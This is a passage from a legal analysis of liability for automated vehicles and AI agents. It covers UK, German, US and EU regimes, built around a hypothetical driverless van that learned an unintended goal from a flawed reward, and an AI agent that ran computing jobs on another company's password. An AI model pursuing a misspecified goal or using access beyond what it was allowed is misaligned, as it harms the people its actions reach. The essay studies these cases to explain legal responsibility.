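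In most traffic cases, the missing mental state makes no difference. Prosecutors can prove speeding or passing a red light without showing what the driver was thinking. Careless driving means driving below the standard of a competent and careful driver, so a court can judge it from the driving itself. Dangerous driving falls far below that standard, and the danger would be obvious to such a driver. The assumption does not apply to penalty charges, such as those for driving in a bus lane, because they do not depend on a driver's state of mind.

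The explanatory notes call section 44(3) self-explanatory and do not list the offences it excludes. On its wording, the subsection must exclude any offence that requires proof of intention, knowledge or recklessness. A human who deliberately drove at a cyclist could be guilty of attempted murder or causing grievous bodily harm with intent. If an automated vehicle steered at a cyclist in the same way, the regulator could treat it as dangerous driving but not as either of those crimes. The subsection probably also excludes the Victorian offence of causing bodily harm by wanton or furious driving, at least where that offence depends on wilful misconduct.

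The assumption can also work against the company. A human driver who fails to stop after a collision can avoid conviction by proving that they did not know it had happened. But if nothing can be proved about the imaginary driver's mind, this defence seems to be unavailable. A vehicle that drove on because its sensors had missed a collision would then commit an infraction.

When a court judges whether a human drove carelessly, it considers what a careful driver could be expected to notice and anything the accused actually knew. Suppose the van's radar detected the cyclist through glare that would have blinded any human driver. A careful driver might not have seen the cyclist, and the assumption appears to prevent the regulator from treating the radar reading as that driver's knowledge. On this reading, the van could hit someone it had detected without committing an infraction, provided that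 a careful human would have hit them too. No court has decided the point yet, and a judge might find a way to avoid this result.

Unlike the presumption of intention that Ayres and Balkin propose, the Act does not need to attribute intentions to a machine, because an infraction leads only to regulatory sanctions. Nobody is convicted of careless driving when an automated vehicle drives carelessly. A company or its managers can still be guilty of the information offences if they mislead the regulator about safety.

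### Suspensions, notices and penalties

Section 8 allows the regulator to vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation without the company's agreement after a single infraction. The regulator may also do so if the company has breached an authorisation requirement, or if the vehicle no longer passes the self-driving test in all the places and conditions that the authorisation covers. If the regulator only suspects one of these things, it can suspend the authorisation while it investigates. The company has rights of appeal.

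One authorisation can cover every vehicle of a type, so a suspension could take an entire fleet off the road. That would be a harsh response to one illegal turn, but the regulator does not have to suspend. According to the explanatory notes, most changes are expected to happen by agreement, and a suspension might be appropriate after, for example, a serious incident. Suspending a whole fleet makes more sense when the cause is an unintended goal, because every van with the same software may have learned the same preference. If the delivery company knowingly kept its vans running after a suspension, it would commit the offence of using them without a driver or an authorised feature.

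The regulator can also issue three kinds of notice to the authorised self-driving entity after an infraction. A compliance notice under section 34 requires the company to take steps that make similar infractions less likely. It can specify the steps or describe the result the company must achieve. In the van case, the regulator would have to choose that result carefully. A notice that demanded fewer recorded near misses would repeat the developer's original mistake, because the van could already meet that demand without driving more safely.

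A redress notice under section 35 requires the company to put right or compensate for the loss, damage, inconvenience or annoyance that road users suffered because of the infraction. If the notice orders a payment, the person owed the money can recover it as a debt. The cyclist could benefit from such a notice, but the main route to compensation is likely to be the van's insurer.

Under section 36, the regulator can impose a financial penalty. Ministers must set a maximum by regulation and may link it to the company's turnover. The penalty can increase daily while a breach continues. The regulator cannot impose a penalty for conduct that has already led to a conviction for one of the main information offences. It can also issue any of the three notices to either company for breaching a regulatory requirement, but it can issue a redress notice only if road users suffered as a result.

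The regulator cannot issue these notices to the authorised self-driving entity for an infraction if an operator's breach of its licensing rules appears to have "wholly caused" it. Suppose an operator sent the van out with bald tyres, and it skidded through a red light although its software had braked correctly. The operator might well have been the whole cause. But suppose the van warned the operator about glare, the operator's staff ignored the warning in breach of the licensing rules, and the van hit the cyclist at full speed. The driving software would still be part of the cause, so the regulator could take action against both companies. Section 8 has no equivalent exception, so the regulator could suspend the van's authorisation even in the bald-tyre case, although it would have little reason to.

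Nearly all of these powers are optional, so the reasons for an infraction may affect how the regulator responds. According to the government-published *Research on automated vehicles and sanctions systems*, the severity of a breach, its impact and perceived intent are among the factors that influence when regulators take enforcement action. A developer that knew its log was unreliable could therefore expect harsher treatment than one that had no way of knowing, even though both committed the same infraction.

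### When the van hits the cyclist

To issue a notice, the regulator has to establish how the van was driving just before it hit the cyclist. Under the Highway Code, drivers dazzled by bright sunlight should slow down and, if necessary, stop. If the van drove into the glare at normal speed and hit a cyclist whom a careful driver would have avoided, a person driving that way would probably be guilty of careless driving. The van would therefore have committed an infraction, and the authorised self-driving entity would be answerable for it.

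The regulator can issue these notices without proving why the van was on that street. It need not examine the reward, rerun the software with a corrected log or decide whether the van had an unintended goal. It would issue the same notices if the van had misclassified the cyclist. This is a considerable advantage over a prosecution or a negligence claim, where the prosecutor or claimant might need months of expert work to show what went wrong and who should have prevented it.

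The reason still matters for preventing the next collision. If the regulator required the company only to make the van slow down in bright sunlight, the van would drive more safely on the sunny street but would keep choosing it. Section 39 requires the government to have arrangements for enquiring into the causes of incidents that might justify sanctions. A good enquiry would look at the van's route choices as well as its speed, but the Act largely leaves the regulator to decide how thorough the enquiry should be.

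### When the van breaks no traffic rule

Now suppose the van was travelling slowly and the cyclist swerved in front of it too late for any driver to stop. The van has probably committed no infraction, because driving along an open street is lawful whatever the reason for choosing it. It probably also committed none on the earlier mornings when it took that street and hit nobody.

The regulator could still act if the company had breached an authorisation requirement. If the regulations required the company to keep an accurate record of near misses, for example, the gaps in the log would justify a compliance notice, a penalty or a suspension, even if nobody had been hurt. But the company might comply with a narrower requirement despite the gaps. The draft United Nations guidelines on data storage cover events such as collisions and emergency manoeuvres. If the van passes too close to a cyclist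 without detecting the near miss, it makes no emergency manoeuvre, so there is no such event to record.

Alternatively, the van may no longer pass the self-driving test on that street in low sun. The regulator could then vary the authorisation to exclude that street in low sun, or make it conditional on the company comparing the log with street camera footage. A company might argue that the van was never safe in low sun and so has not stopped being safe, but a court would be unlikely to accept this.

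A more serious difficulty is that the test sets a minimum standard. In the earlier example, the sunny street was twice as dangerous as the parallel one. But the regulator would compare the van with a careful and competent human on the sunny street, who might have had just as many near misses there. The van would then be acceptably safe wherever it drove, and would pass the test even though it habitually chose the more dangerous street. Draft principle 6 refers to minimising risk, which gives the regulator some basis for objecting, but it is not clear that the principle covers choice of route.

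The government must also monitor the general performance of authorised vehicles and publish a report each year. Under section 40, ministers can require police forces and councils to report relevant incidents they learn of through their work. This could help, because complaints to a council about close passes on one street are evidence missing from the van's log. But police seldom hear about near misses, and a national report may not reveal a problem on a single street. If the developer has not noticed that its log is wrong, the regulator may not find out until the van hits someone.

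### What is in force

The government has been bringing the Act into force in stages. Jones Day's *Driverless vehicles on British roads operating under the self-driving pilot scheme* (2026) explains that ministers decided in June 2025 to bring commercial pilots forward by a year. They therefore started the permit scheme for passenger services before the rest of the Act. Lightwood announced the scheme's regulations in April 2026 in *Automated passenger services permitting scheme* (2026). The scheme took effect on 15 May, but Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93* notes that the section on civil sanctions for breaching a permit did not start then.

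A permit allows a company to carry passengers without complying with the usual taxi, private hire and bus legislation. A service that resembles a taxi also needs the consent of the local licensing authority. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) discusses the criteria for consent in London, including road danger, congestion and accessibility. A permit does not give anyone a user-in-charge's immunity or make a company an authorised self-driving entity.

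According to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), the Act's restrictions on marketing take effect on 7 January 2027. They reserve certain terms for authorised vehicles so that buyers of cars with driver assistance do not think they can stop watching the road.

The rest of the scheme should follow in the second half of 2027, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The regulator cannot authorise any vehicle until the statement of safety principles takes effect. The consultation on the draft statement, which Lightwood opened in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), ran from 17 June to 9 September 2026. The industry body ITS UK supports the draft as a "strong and sensible foundation" in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles*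 (2026). As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have published its response. It must still lay a final statement before Parliament, and both Houses must approve it.

If the van had hit the cyclist in December 2026, the regulator would have had no authorised self-driving entity to sanction. The passenger permit scheme would not have applied either, since the van carried only parcels. The cyclist would have had to rely on the law on insurance, defective products and negligence.

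## Who pays the person injured by a driverless vehicle

Insurance would probably pay the cyclist soonest, if the van falls within the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*. Under the Act, the vehicle's insurer must compensate the injured person first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. The cyclist does not have to show that the van was defective or had an unintended goal, or that any company was careless.

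Conventional motor insurance would help the cyclist much less. Hogan Lovells' *The road ahead* explains that it covers damage caused by the driver's fault, whereas an accident involving an automated vehicle is more likely to arise from a fault in the vehicle. Without the 2018 Act, the cyclist would have to establish which company was liable before any insurer had to pay.

### Which vehicles qualify

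The Act applies to vehicles on a list that the Secretary of State must keep. The list covers vehicles that can safely and lawfully drive themselves in at least some circumstances, so cars whose drivers must keep watch do not qualify. The main rule on payment, *Liability of insurers etc where accident caused by automated vehicle*, has been in force since 21 April 2021. But ministers had not published a list by February 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* (2026), largely because so few automated vehicles were on British roads.

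The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* is due to replace the list, so that any vehicle the regulator authorises will qualify. Until then, a person hit by an unlisted vehicle cannot use the 2018 Act, even if the vehicle was driving itself, and must instead prove a claim against a particular company or person. We can follow the cyclist's £400,000 through the 2018 Act if we assume that this change has taken effect and the regulator has authorised the van.

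### Claiming from the insurer

The cyclist must show that the van caused the accident while driving itself on a road or other public place in Great Britain, that the van was insured, and that the accident caused the injury. The van need only be a partial cause, so another driver's mistake does not by itself defeat the claim. The van's records should show whether it was driving itself. The Department for Transport expects insurers to rely heavily on such data, because a van with nobody aboard has no driver to describe the collision.

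The insurer must pay for death, personal injury and damage to property. The cyclist's £400,000 all follows from an injury, so all of it qualifies, and the Act sets no upper limit on payments for injury. For property damage, the limit is the same as for compulsory motor insurance, currently £1.2 million per accident. The rule does not cover damage to the van or to parcels it was carrying for payment.

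Causation is harder to prove if the van drove faultlessly. Suppose again the van was travelling slowly and the cyclist swerved in front of it too late for any driver to stop. The collision could not have happened without the van, but courts do not treat everything necessary for an accident as a legal cause of it. The Act does not define "cause". The insurer would argue that the cyclist alone caused the collision. The cyclist could reply that the van was there only because it had learned to choose a street twice as dangerous.

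The cyclist's argument is stronger than it would be if the van had simply taken a wrong turning, because the van's preference exposed cyclists to more danger. A court might still think the choice of street had too little to do with the swerve. An unintended goal can therefore matter to the cyclist's claim, but probably only when nothing was wrong with the driving.

If the van belonged to a public body that the law exempts from buying motor insurance, its owner would have to pay instead. Victims of other uninsured vehicles usually turn to the Motor Insurers' Bureau, the insurer of last resort. The Department for Transport is working with the bureau to make sure people hit by uninsured automated vehicles can also get compensation.

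### If the cyclist was partly to blame

Carelessness by the cyclist reduces the payment, as it would in a claim against a human driver. Courts normally compare the fault of the people involved to decide the reduction. Since a van cannot be at fault, the Act tells courts to treat its behaviour as the fault of whoever must pay, here the insurer. If a court decided that turning without looking made the cyclist 25 percent responsible for the injury, the insurer would pay £300,000.

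A person in charge of an automated vehicle can also claim for their own injuries, which compulsory motor insurance would not normally cover. But the insurer owes them nothing if the accident was caused entirely by their negligence in letting the vehicle start driving itself when it was not appropriate.

### Altered or outdated software

An accident may be the direct result of an insured person making software changes that the policy prohibits, or failing to install an update that they knew, or should have known, was safety-critical. The policy can then exclude or limit payment for that person's own injuries, but it cannot reduce what the insurer pays the cyclist, who is not insured under it. The insurer must pay the cyclist first and can then recover the money from the insured person, to the extent that the policy allows.

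Suppose the developer had discovered the missing near misses and released corrected software, but the delivery company had not installed it. The cyclist would still receive £400,000. The insurer could then seek that sum from the delivery company, but only if the company should have known that the update was safety-critical, which under the Act means that the van would be unsafe to use without it. If the developer had described the update only as "improved logging", the delivery company could reasonably say that it had no idea, so the wording of the update notice could decide which company bears the loss.

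### How the insurer gets its money back

The insurer gains the right to recover from others once a judgment, an arbitration award or an enforceable agreement has fixed the amount it must pay the cyclist. Under section 5, anyone else who was liable to the cyclist is then "under the same liability" to the insurer. The insurer has two years to sue.

The insurer must prove whatever the cyclist would have had to prove in a claim against that company. It could try to show that the van was defective, or that the developer caused the injury by carelessly relying on an incomplete log. If it succeeds against the developer, it can recover the £400,000, or £300,000 if the cyclist was 25 percent responsible. If it cannot prove that anyone else was liable, it bears the loss itself and will probably pass it on through higher premiums.

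The insurer cannot profit from a claim against the developer. If the cyclist accepted an early settlement of £350,000 and the insurer then recovered £400,000 from the developer, the insurer would have to pay the cyclist the extra £50,000.

The insurer therefore still has to answer the difficult questions about the reward and the log, but only after the cyclist has been paid. An insurer can afford expert witnesses more easily than most injured people. If it covers a whole fleet, it may also notice that several claims come from the same street. Insurers have asked for location data from automated vehicles, and the draft United Nations rules would attach a location to each event a vehicle records. Manufacturers generally support sharing data to settle liability but want disclosure to be proportionate. The insurer would still need evidence from outside the van's log.

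This arrangement protects the cyclist well, but it may do less to encourage developers to prevent unintended goals. Proving that a reward caused a collision could cost more than £400,000, so the insurer might reasonably decide not to sue the developer. The delivery company could then face higher premiums for the developer's mistake. The developer would feel financial pressure only if insurers charged more to cover vans that use its software, or if customers began to avoid those vans.

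The Act also treats similar victims differently. A cyclist hit by a human-driven van in the same low sun would have to prove that the driver was careless. The best justification for this difference is that a driver's carelessness is usually much easier to prove than a fault in a learned driving system.

### Germany's keeper and technical supervisor

Germany avoids this difference because it applies strict liability to motor vehicles generally. Under section 7 of its Road Traffic Act, a vehicle's keeper is liable for death, injury or property damage that arises from the vehicle's operation. The keeper is whoever runs the vehicle at their own expense and controls its use, which in the van case would be the delivery company. The cyclist would not have to prove fault. The keeper could escape liability only for force majeure, meaning an extraordinary external event, and a driving system that has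 learned the wrong goal would not qualify. The cyclist could claim directly from the keeper's insurer. Any carelessness by the cyclist could again reduce the award.

Unlike the British Act, German law caps the keeper's strict liability for injury. When automated or autonomous driving causes an accident, the cap is €10 million for all deaths and injuries and €2 million for property damage, twice the usual limits. The cyclist's loss is far below the cap, but a crash involving a driverless bus could exceed it. Victims seeking more would have to prove that someone was at fault or bring a product liability claim.

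In 2021, Germany added rules for driverless vehicles. Each vehicle must have a technical supervisor, a person who can deactivate it and approve manoeuvres remotely. If an obstruction blocks the lane, for example, the vehicle can propose a way round it and the supervisor decides whether to allow it. The supervisor must also respond to warnings about the vehicle's condition, switch off autonomous driving when the system indicates that it's necessary, and contact any passengers after the vehicle stops itself safely.

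A supervisor who neglects these duties could be liable for negligence, and the keeper's compulsory insurance must also cover the supervisor. But in the van case the supervisor, like Britain's no-user-in-charge operator, would probably have done nothing wrong, because the van never sent a fault alert or a request for help. The cyclist would still be paid because the keeper's liability does not depend on the supervisor's conduct.

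### Who counts as the operator in the United States

American states have mostly dealt with whom the police should hold responsible when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. A 2017 Texas law treats the owner of the automated driving system as the vehicle's operator, but only for assessing compliance with traffic and motor vehicle laws. Florida treats the driving system itself as the operator. Neither rule establishes who must compensate an injured cyclist, and the driving system that Florida treats as the operator has no money to pay.

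Under the Texas rule, if the delivery company bought the van but only licensed its software, the developer might be the owner of the driving system. A traffic citation would then go to the company that could fix the software. But the cyclist would ordinarily still have to prove negligence or a defect, though a breach of traffic law could help prove negligence. Michigan goes further for certain ride services run by vehicle manufacturers, requiring the manufacturer to assume liability for incidents in which the automated driving system is at fault. Deciding when the system is at fault may still require much of the same evidence.

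California places most of its duties on the manufacturer that holds the permit to deploy the vehicles. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the manufacturer to show that it can pay court judgments for deaths, injuries and property damage. The statute, in AGORA's *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)*, requires $5 million in insurance, a surety bond or self-insurance. This makes it more likely that money will be available, but an injured cyclist must still prove a claim. A surety bond, for example, pays only if the manufacturer fails to pay a final judgment.

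The manufacturer must also keep, for three years, sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. The data would help show whether the van detected the cyclist.

Congress has not settled the matter either. The House passed the SELF DRIVE Act in 2017, but it stalled in the Senate. The bill would have limited the states' power to regulate how automated vehicles perform, while preserving ordinary claims for compensation. Other bills followed, but as of early December 2026 Congress does not appear to have enacted a general law on automated vehicles. The federal safety regulator collects crash reports and oversees recalls, but neither compensates an injured person.

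### California's notices of noncompliance

Since 1 July 2026, a California police officer who sees a driverless car apparently break a traffic law has been able to issue a notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance to its manufacturer. The notice must include the alleged violation, its time and place, and the vehicle's licence plate, and confirm that the autonomous technology was engaged. The manufacturer must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer has marked it for priority review because the driving seemed dangerous. The DMV can then demand camera footage, sensor data and the system's steering and braking commands.

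A notice is not a fine, and under the statute in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code* (2025), it creates no presumption that the vehicle is unsafe and the manufacturer can dispute it. The vehicle-safety expert Philip Koopman argues in ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light* that a fine of several hundred dollars would mean little to a large company anyway. Koopman sees some merit in the view that counting violations is enough to motivate companies, but thinks the consequences are what matter.

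It is not yet clear how much police have used the notices, but the DMV has already taken much stronger action. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the DMV barred Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways from 11 November 2026. Three robotaxis had entered a construction closure on Highway 101, and in a separate incident a Waymo had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic. The DMV cited repeated incursions into construction zones that continued despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo said the incidents near the Highway 101 site involved no injuries or collisions.

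The DMV therefore acted on a pattern of behaviour before it had hurt anyone, as a regulator would need to do with an unintended goal. But this pattern was easy to see because the robotaxis were entering places closed to traffic. The van's preference for the sunny street breaks no traffic law, so an officer would have no reason to issue a notice. If the van regularly passed cyclists too closely there, notices could still provide evidence from outside its log.

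### How the regimes compare

The table compares what would happen to the cyclist under each regime, assuming that the British Act covers the van.

| | Who pays first | What the victim must prove | Cap on injury compensation | Who bears the final cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | The vehicle's insurer | The self-driving vehicle caused the accident and the injury | None | The insurer, unless it proves that someone else was liable |
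| Germany | The keeper, usually through its insurer | The injury arose from the vehicle's operation | €10 million per accident without proof of fault | The keeper's insurer, unless it can recover from someone else, such as the manufacturer |
| Texas and California | Usually nobody until a settlement or judgment | Negligence or a defect, in most cases | No special cap for automated vehicles, but the available insurance may run out | The liable company or its insurer |

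The British and German rules are clearly better for the cyclist than the American ones, because payment does not depend on explaining how the van learned to behave as it did. The British rule is more generous for very large injury claims, while the German rule has the advantage of treating victims of human and automated driving alike.

### Why nobody pays the computing bill first

The company that lost £400,000 in the computing-bill case has no comparable insurer to claim from. The 2018 Act covers only vehicles, and British law does not require the firm that deployed the AI agent to insure against what the agent does. The firm may have bought liability insurance, but that would ordinarily pay only after the firm was found liable, and it might exclude this kind of loss.

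Extending the Act to AI agents would not be enough, because it covers only injury and property damage. If the driverless van had broken down across a warehouse entrance and cost the warehouse owner £400,000 in lost business, without hitting anyone or damaging anything, the van's insurer would owe the warehouse owner nothing under the Act. German keeper liability and California's financial requirements are also limited to physical harm.

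If the company has insurance against unauthorised use of its computers, its insurer might pay the bill and then pursue the firm or the developer, but only because the company had bought that protection itself. Otherwise the company must find out whose agent used the password, which is harder than identifying a van by its number plate, and then prove that someone is legally liable for a purely financial loss.

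## Claiming that the product was defective

An insurer that has paid the cyclist needs a legal ground for recovering the money from the van's developer or manufacturer. Product liability may provide one, because it makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by its defective product, even if no one was careless. The claimant must show that the thing is a product, that it was defective, that the defect caused the harm and that the law covers this kind of loss. The manufacturer may still have a defence. An unintended goal raises difficulties at nearly every stage, and the European Union has gone furthest in rewriting its law to deal with them.

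### The new European directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Suppose the manufacturer first sold the van in 2027 and it hit the cyclist in Dublin.

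Under the old directive, lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. The new one treats software as a product, whether it sits on a device or runs in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. Information is not a product, so the directive does not cover the contents of an e-book. It also does not cover free, open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a business, but a company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for any defects in that software.

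The van and its driving system are therefore both products. The cyclist could claim the full amount from the van's manufacturer or from the developer, which counts as the manufacturer of a component. The supplier of the logging software would also be liable if that software made the van defective. If the van's manufacturer were outside the Union, the cyclist could claim from the importer. The delivery company would not ordinarily be liable, because it only uses the van. It could become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modified the van without the manufacturer's consent, for example by retraining the driving system on its own routes.

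A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The test is objective, so it doesn't matter how careful the developer was. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a line in the manual about unexpected route preferences would not protect the manufacturer. Releasing a better version later does not in itself prove that the earlier one was defective.

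The court must also consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. The preamble adds that a company that designs a product able to develop "unexpected behaviour" should still be liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A preamble guides courts but does not create liability by itself. This sentence also follows a passage about learning after sale, so it may not apply to the van, which learned its preference in training. But it would be strange to hold a manufacturer liable for a preference the van learned after sale and not for one it already had when it was sold.

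If the van drove into the glare at normal speed, the cyclist should be able to show a defect fairly easily, since the public can expect a driverless van to avoid anyone a careful driver would avoid. If the van was travelling slowly and the cyclist swerved in front of it, the claim would have to rest on the choice of street. The cyclist would have a good argument that the public is entitled to expect a van not to choose a street twice as dangerous as the one beside it, but causation would be as uncertain as in the claim against the insurer.

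### Evidence and presumptions under the directive

The cyclist has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But once the cyclist has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the defendant must disclose the relevant evidence it has. The court can require the defendant to present technical material in a form that is easy to understand, and the defendant may have to compile existing evidence into a new document. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who attends a hearing.

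This should give the cyclist the developer's test results and the code that calculated the reward. It probably does not require the developer to rerun the van in a simulator with a corrected log, because that would produce new evidence rather than organise existing evidence. The cyclist may therefore have no access to the best test for an unintended goal.

The directive makes up for some of this with presumptions, which the defendant can rebut. The court must presume that a product was defective if:

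- the defendant fails to disclose evidence as required;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage; or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use.

A van without the recording equipment that the law requires would fall under the second of these. If a van has a recorder that misses near-collisions in low sun, whether it falls under the second depends on what the law requires it to record. A van driving smoothly down the wrong street is not much like the preamble's example of an obvious malfunction, a glass bottle that explodes.

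Another presumption suits unintended goals better. It applies when technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, even after disclosure. The cyclist then has to show only that the van was likely to be defective, or that the defect was a likely cause of the injury. The preamble mentions machine learning as a complex technology, and notes that a claimant might otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The cyclist would not have to explain them, or even say what makes this system hard to understand.

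How much the presumption helps claimants depends on the country. Many European courts ordinarily require a high degree of probability, so having to show only that something is "likely" makes a claim easier to prove. Irish courts already ask whether something is more likely than not, so the presumption may help less there.

### The manufacturer's defences

A manufacturer can usually escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. The directive removes this defence for defects in software that the manufacturer still controls, and being able to supply updates counts as control. If the van had learned its preference on the road, the manufacturer would still be liable as long as it could update the van.

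Someone else's contribution to the harm does not reduce what the manufacturer owes either. Suppose the developer had released corrected software and the delivery company had not installed it. The van was defective when it went on sale, so the cyclist could still recover the full amount from the manufacturer. The manufacturer might then seek a contribution from the delivery company under national law. Only the cyclist's own fault could reduce the award.

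The development-risk defence is more important for unintended goals. It protects a manufacturer that proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, regardless of what the manufacturer knew. The defence should fail for the van because no new science was needed to compare the log with street-camera footage, which would have exposed the missing near misses.

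A developer that rewarded the right thing would have a better argument, because a system that learned the wrong goal can behave perfectly until circumstances change. The claimant would reply that researchers demonstrated this problem experimentally in 2021, so testers should have known to vary the circumstances.

The defence refers both to the time of sale and to the period when the product was within the manufacturer's control. If courts consider that whole period, a testing method published in 2029 could defeat the defence for a van sold in 2027 that still receives updates. This would give developers a good reason to keep testing products they have already sold.

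Member states can also keep existing laws that exclude the defence, or exclude it for specific types of product if the public interest justifies doing so. Finland and Luxembourg excluded it altogether under the old directive. A country that wanted manufacturers to bear the risk of undiscoverable goals could try to exclude it for driverless vehicles alone.

### The British Act and its proposed reform

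Great Britain still relies on the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which put the old European directive into British law. The Act covers goods and electricity, and its definition of goods expressly includes vehicles, so the van qualifies. The status of "pure software", which is not part of any physical product, is unsettled pending a Law Commission review, according to CMS's *UKJT consultation*.

This produces odd results. If the van's driving system chose the sunny street, the cyclist could claim under the Act. But if the delivery company used an online route planner that favoured sunny streets in the same way, the planner might not be a product. The cyclist would then have to argue that the van was defective for following the planner's directions, or prove that somebody was careless.

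Under the British test, which is close to the European one, a product is defective if its safety is "not such as persons generally are entitled to expect". But the Act has no special rules on disclosure and no presumptions for complex cases. The Law Commission's *Product liability* notes that the few reported cases suggest claimants can have serious difficulty proving defect and causation when the technology is complex.

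The British development-risk defence also looks more generous to manufacturers. It depends on whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect", which sounds like a test of ordinary industry practice. The European Commission sued the United Kingdom over this wording, but in 1997 the Court of Justice was not persuaded that British courts would apply it more leniently than the directive allowed.

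On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission published proposals that would bring the law closer to the new directive. The definition of a product would include AI systems, whether embedded in a device or supplied digitally, and the design features of online platforms. Online marketplaces and fulfilment companies could be liable. The existing defences would stay, with changes to suit digital products.

The Commission also proposes a rebuttable presumption of defect and a "risk-sharing mechanism" for cases with "exceptional" evidential difficulties. Proving what a trained system was pursuing is very hard, but if such claims became routine, a defendant could argue that the difficulty was normal for AI and therefore not exceptional. The directive's word, "excessive", avoids this problem because a difficulty can be both common and excessive.

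Consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to publish its final report late that year. Parliament would then have to legislate, so someone injured in 2027 is unlikely to benefit. The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) gives another reason for reform, that a suitable regime would help insurers price the risks of new technology. That matters in the van case, where the insurer pays first and needs to know how likely it is to recover the money.

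Northern Ireland's law will change sooner. It will incorporate the new directive by 9 December 2026, according to CMS's *Product Liability reform*. Someone injured by defective software in Belfast may soon have a much better claim than someone injured in Liverpool.

### The American tests for a defect

In the United States, product liability is mainly state law. Courts usually distinguish manufacturing defects, in which an item departs from its intended design, from design defects and inadequate warnings.

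A claimant might argue that an unintended goal is a manufacturing defect, because the developer intended safe driving and training produced something else. Winning this argument would help the claimant, because a manufacturer is liable for a manufacturing defect even if it took every possible care. But courts normally look for such a defect by comparing the item with its specifications or with others from the same production line, and every copy of the van's software is identical. Most courts would probably regard the reward and the training as part of the design.

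States use two main tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The test works well if the van hits a cyclist in plain view, but less well for the van's choice of street, because ordinary people may have no expectations about how a driverless van plans its route. California's courts restrict the test to cases in which everyday experience gives people a reasonable idea of how safe the product should be.

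Under the reasonable-alternative-design test, the claimant must show that a different design would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and that leaving it out made the product unreasonably unsafe. Suppose the preference causes a fleet of vans to injure one extra cyclist a year, at a cost of £400,000. Checking the log against street cameras and retraining the vans would cost £100,000 a year and prevent nearly all of these injuries. The claimant has a strong case because the alternative costs much less than the harm it avoids. If the alternative cost £2 million a year, the developer would have the better argument, although courts also consider factors other than money.

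A claimant does not always have to identify the defect. Courts may infer one if the accident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and other causes do not fully explain it. In 2013 a federal judge in California used this reasoning to let a claim against Toyota proceed, although the claimant's experts could not identify the precise software fault that had made a car accelerate. The inference could help the cyclist if the van drove straight into them on a clear road, but not if they argue that the van was wrong to choose that street, since choosing a street is not a malfunction.

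### Whether an American court will treat an AI service as a product

These tests apply only if the court accepts that the AI system is a product. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the best-known ruling on this question for chatbots. Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had talked extensively with its chatbots, died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product where her claims concerned defects in the app, such as poor age checks, rather than ideas or expression in the conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court has reviewed this reasoning.

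The distinction between the app and the ideas in it should help people harmed by AI agents. A company can argue that a chatbot's reply is expression, but that argument is much harder to make when an agent uses another company's password to run computing jobs.

American courts remain divided over what counts as a product. Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026) carries the abstract of an article by Mindy Duffourc, a law scholar at Maastricht University, who notes that the same gambling app was a product in one state and not in another. Even if every court agreed that AI systems are products, Duffourc argues, the tests for defects would still be a problem because they suit static conditions, such as a weak bolt, rather than behaviour. The law can require a person or company to behave reasonably, but a product cannot be careless. The Automated Vehicles Act deals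 with this for traffic infractions by comparing the vehicle with a human driver, but many of the things AI agents do have no obvious human comparison.

Florida is suing OpenAI on grounds that do not require proof of a defect. The Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, relies on the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices and seeks a court order to end what it calls a public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing that it was dangerous, and it seeks to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. The complaint refers to ChatGPT as both a product and an online service, but a claim about misleading marketing can succeed in either case.

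A claim like this could cover an unintended goal if the goal made the company's promises false. It would be little help to a cyclist who had never seen the van's advertising. The complaint also shows how many companies may be involved in a single system. It names five OpenAI entities, including the one that develops ChatGPT, the one that owns the technology, and the foundation that publishes the rules for how the models should behave.

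Congress could settle whether AI is a product. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and allow claims against developers in federal court. Congress does not appear to have passed it as of early December 2026, but interest in the subject has grown. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that by the start of October 2026, senators from both parties were calling for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. The senators argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent cyberattacks by rogue agents.

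### Benavides v. Tesla

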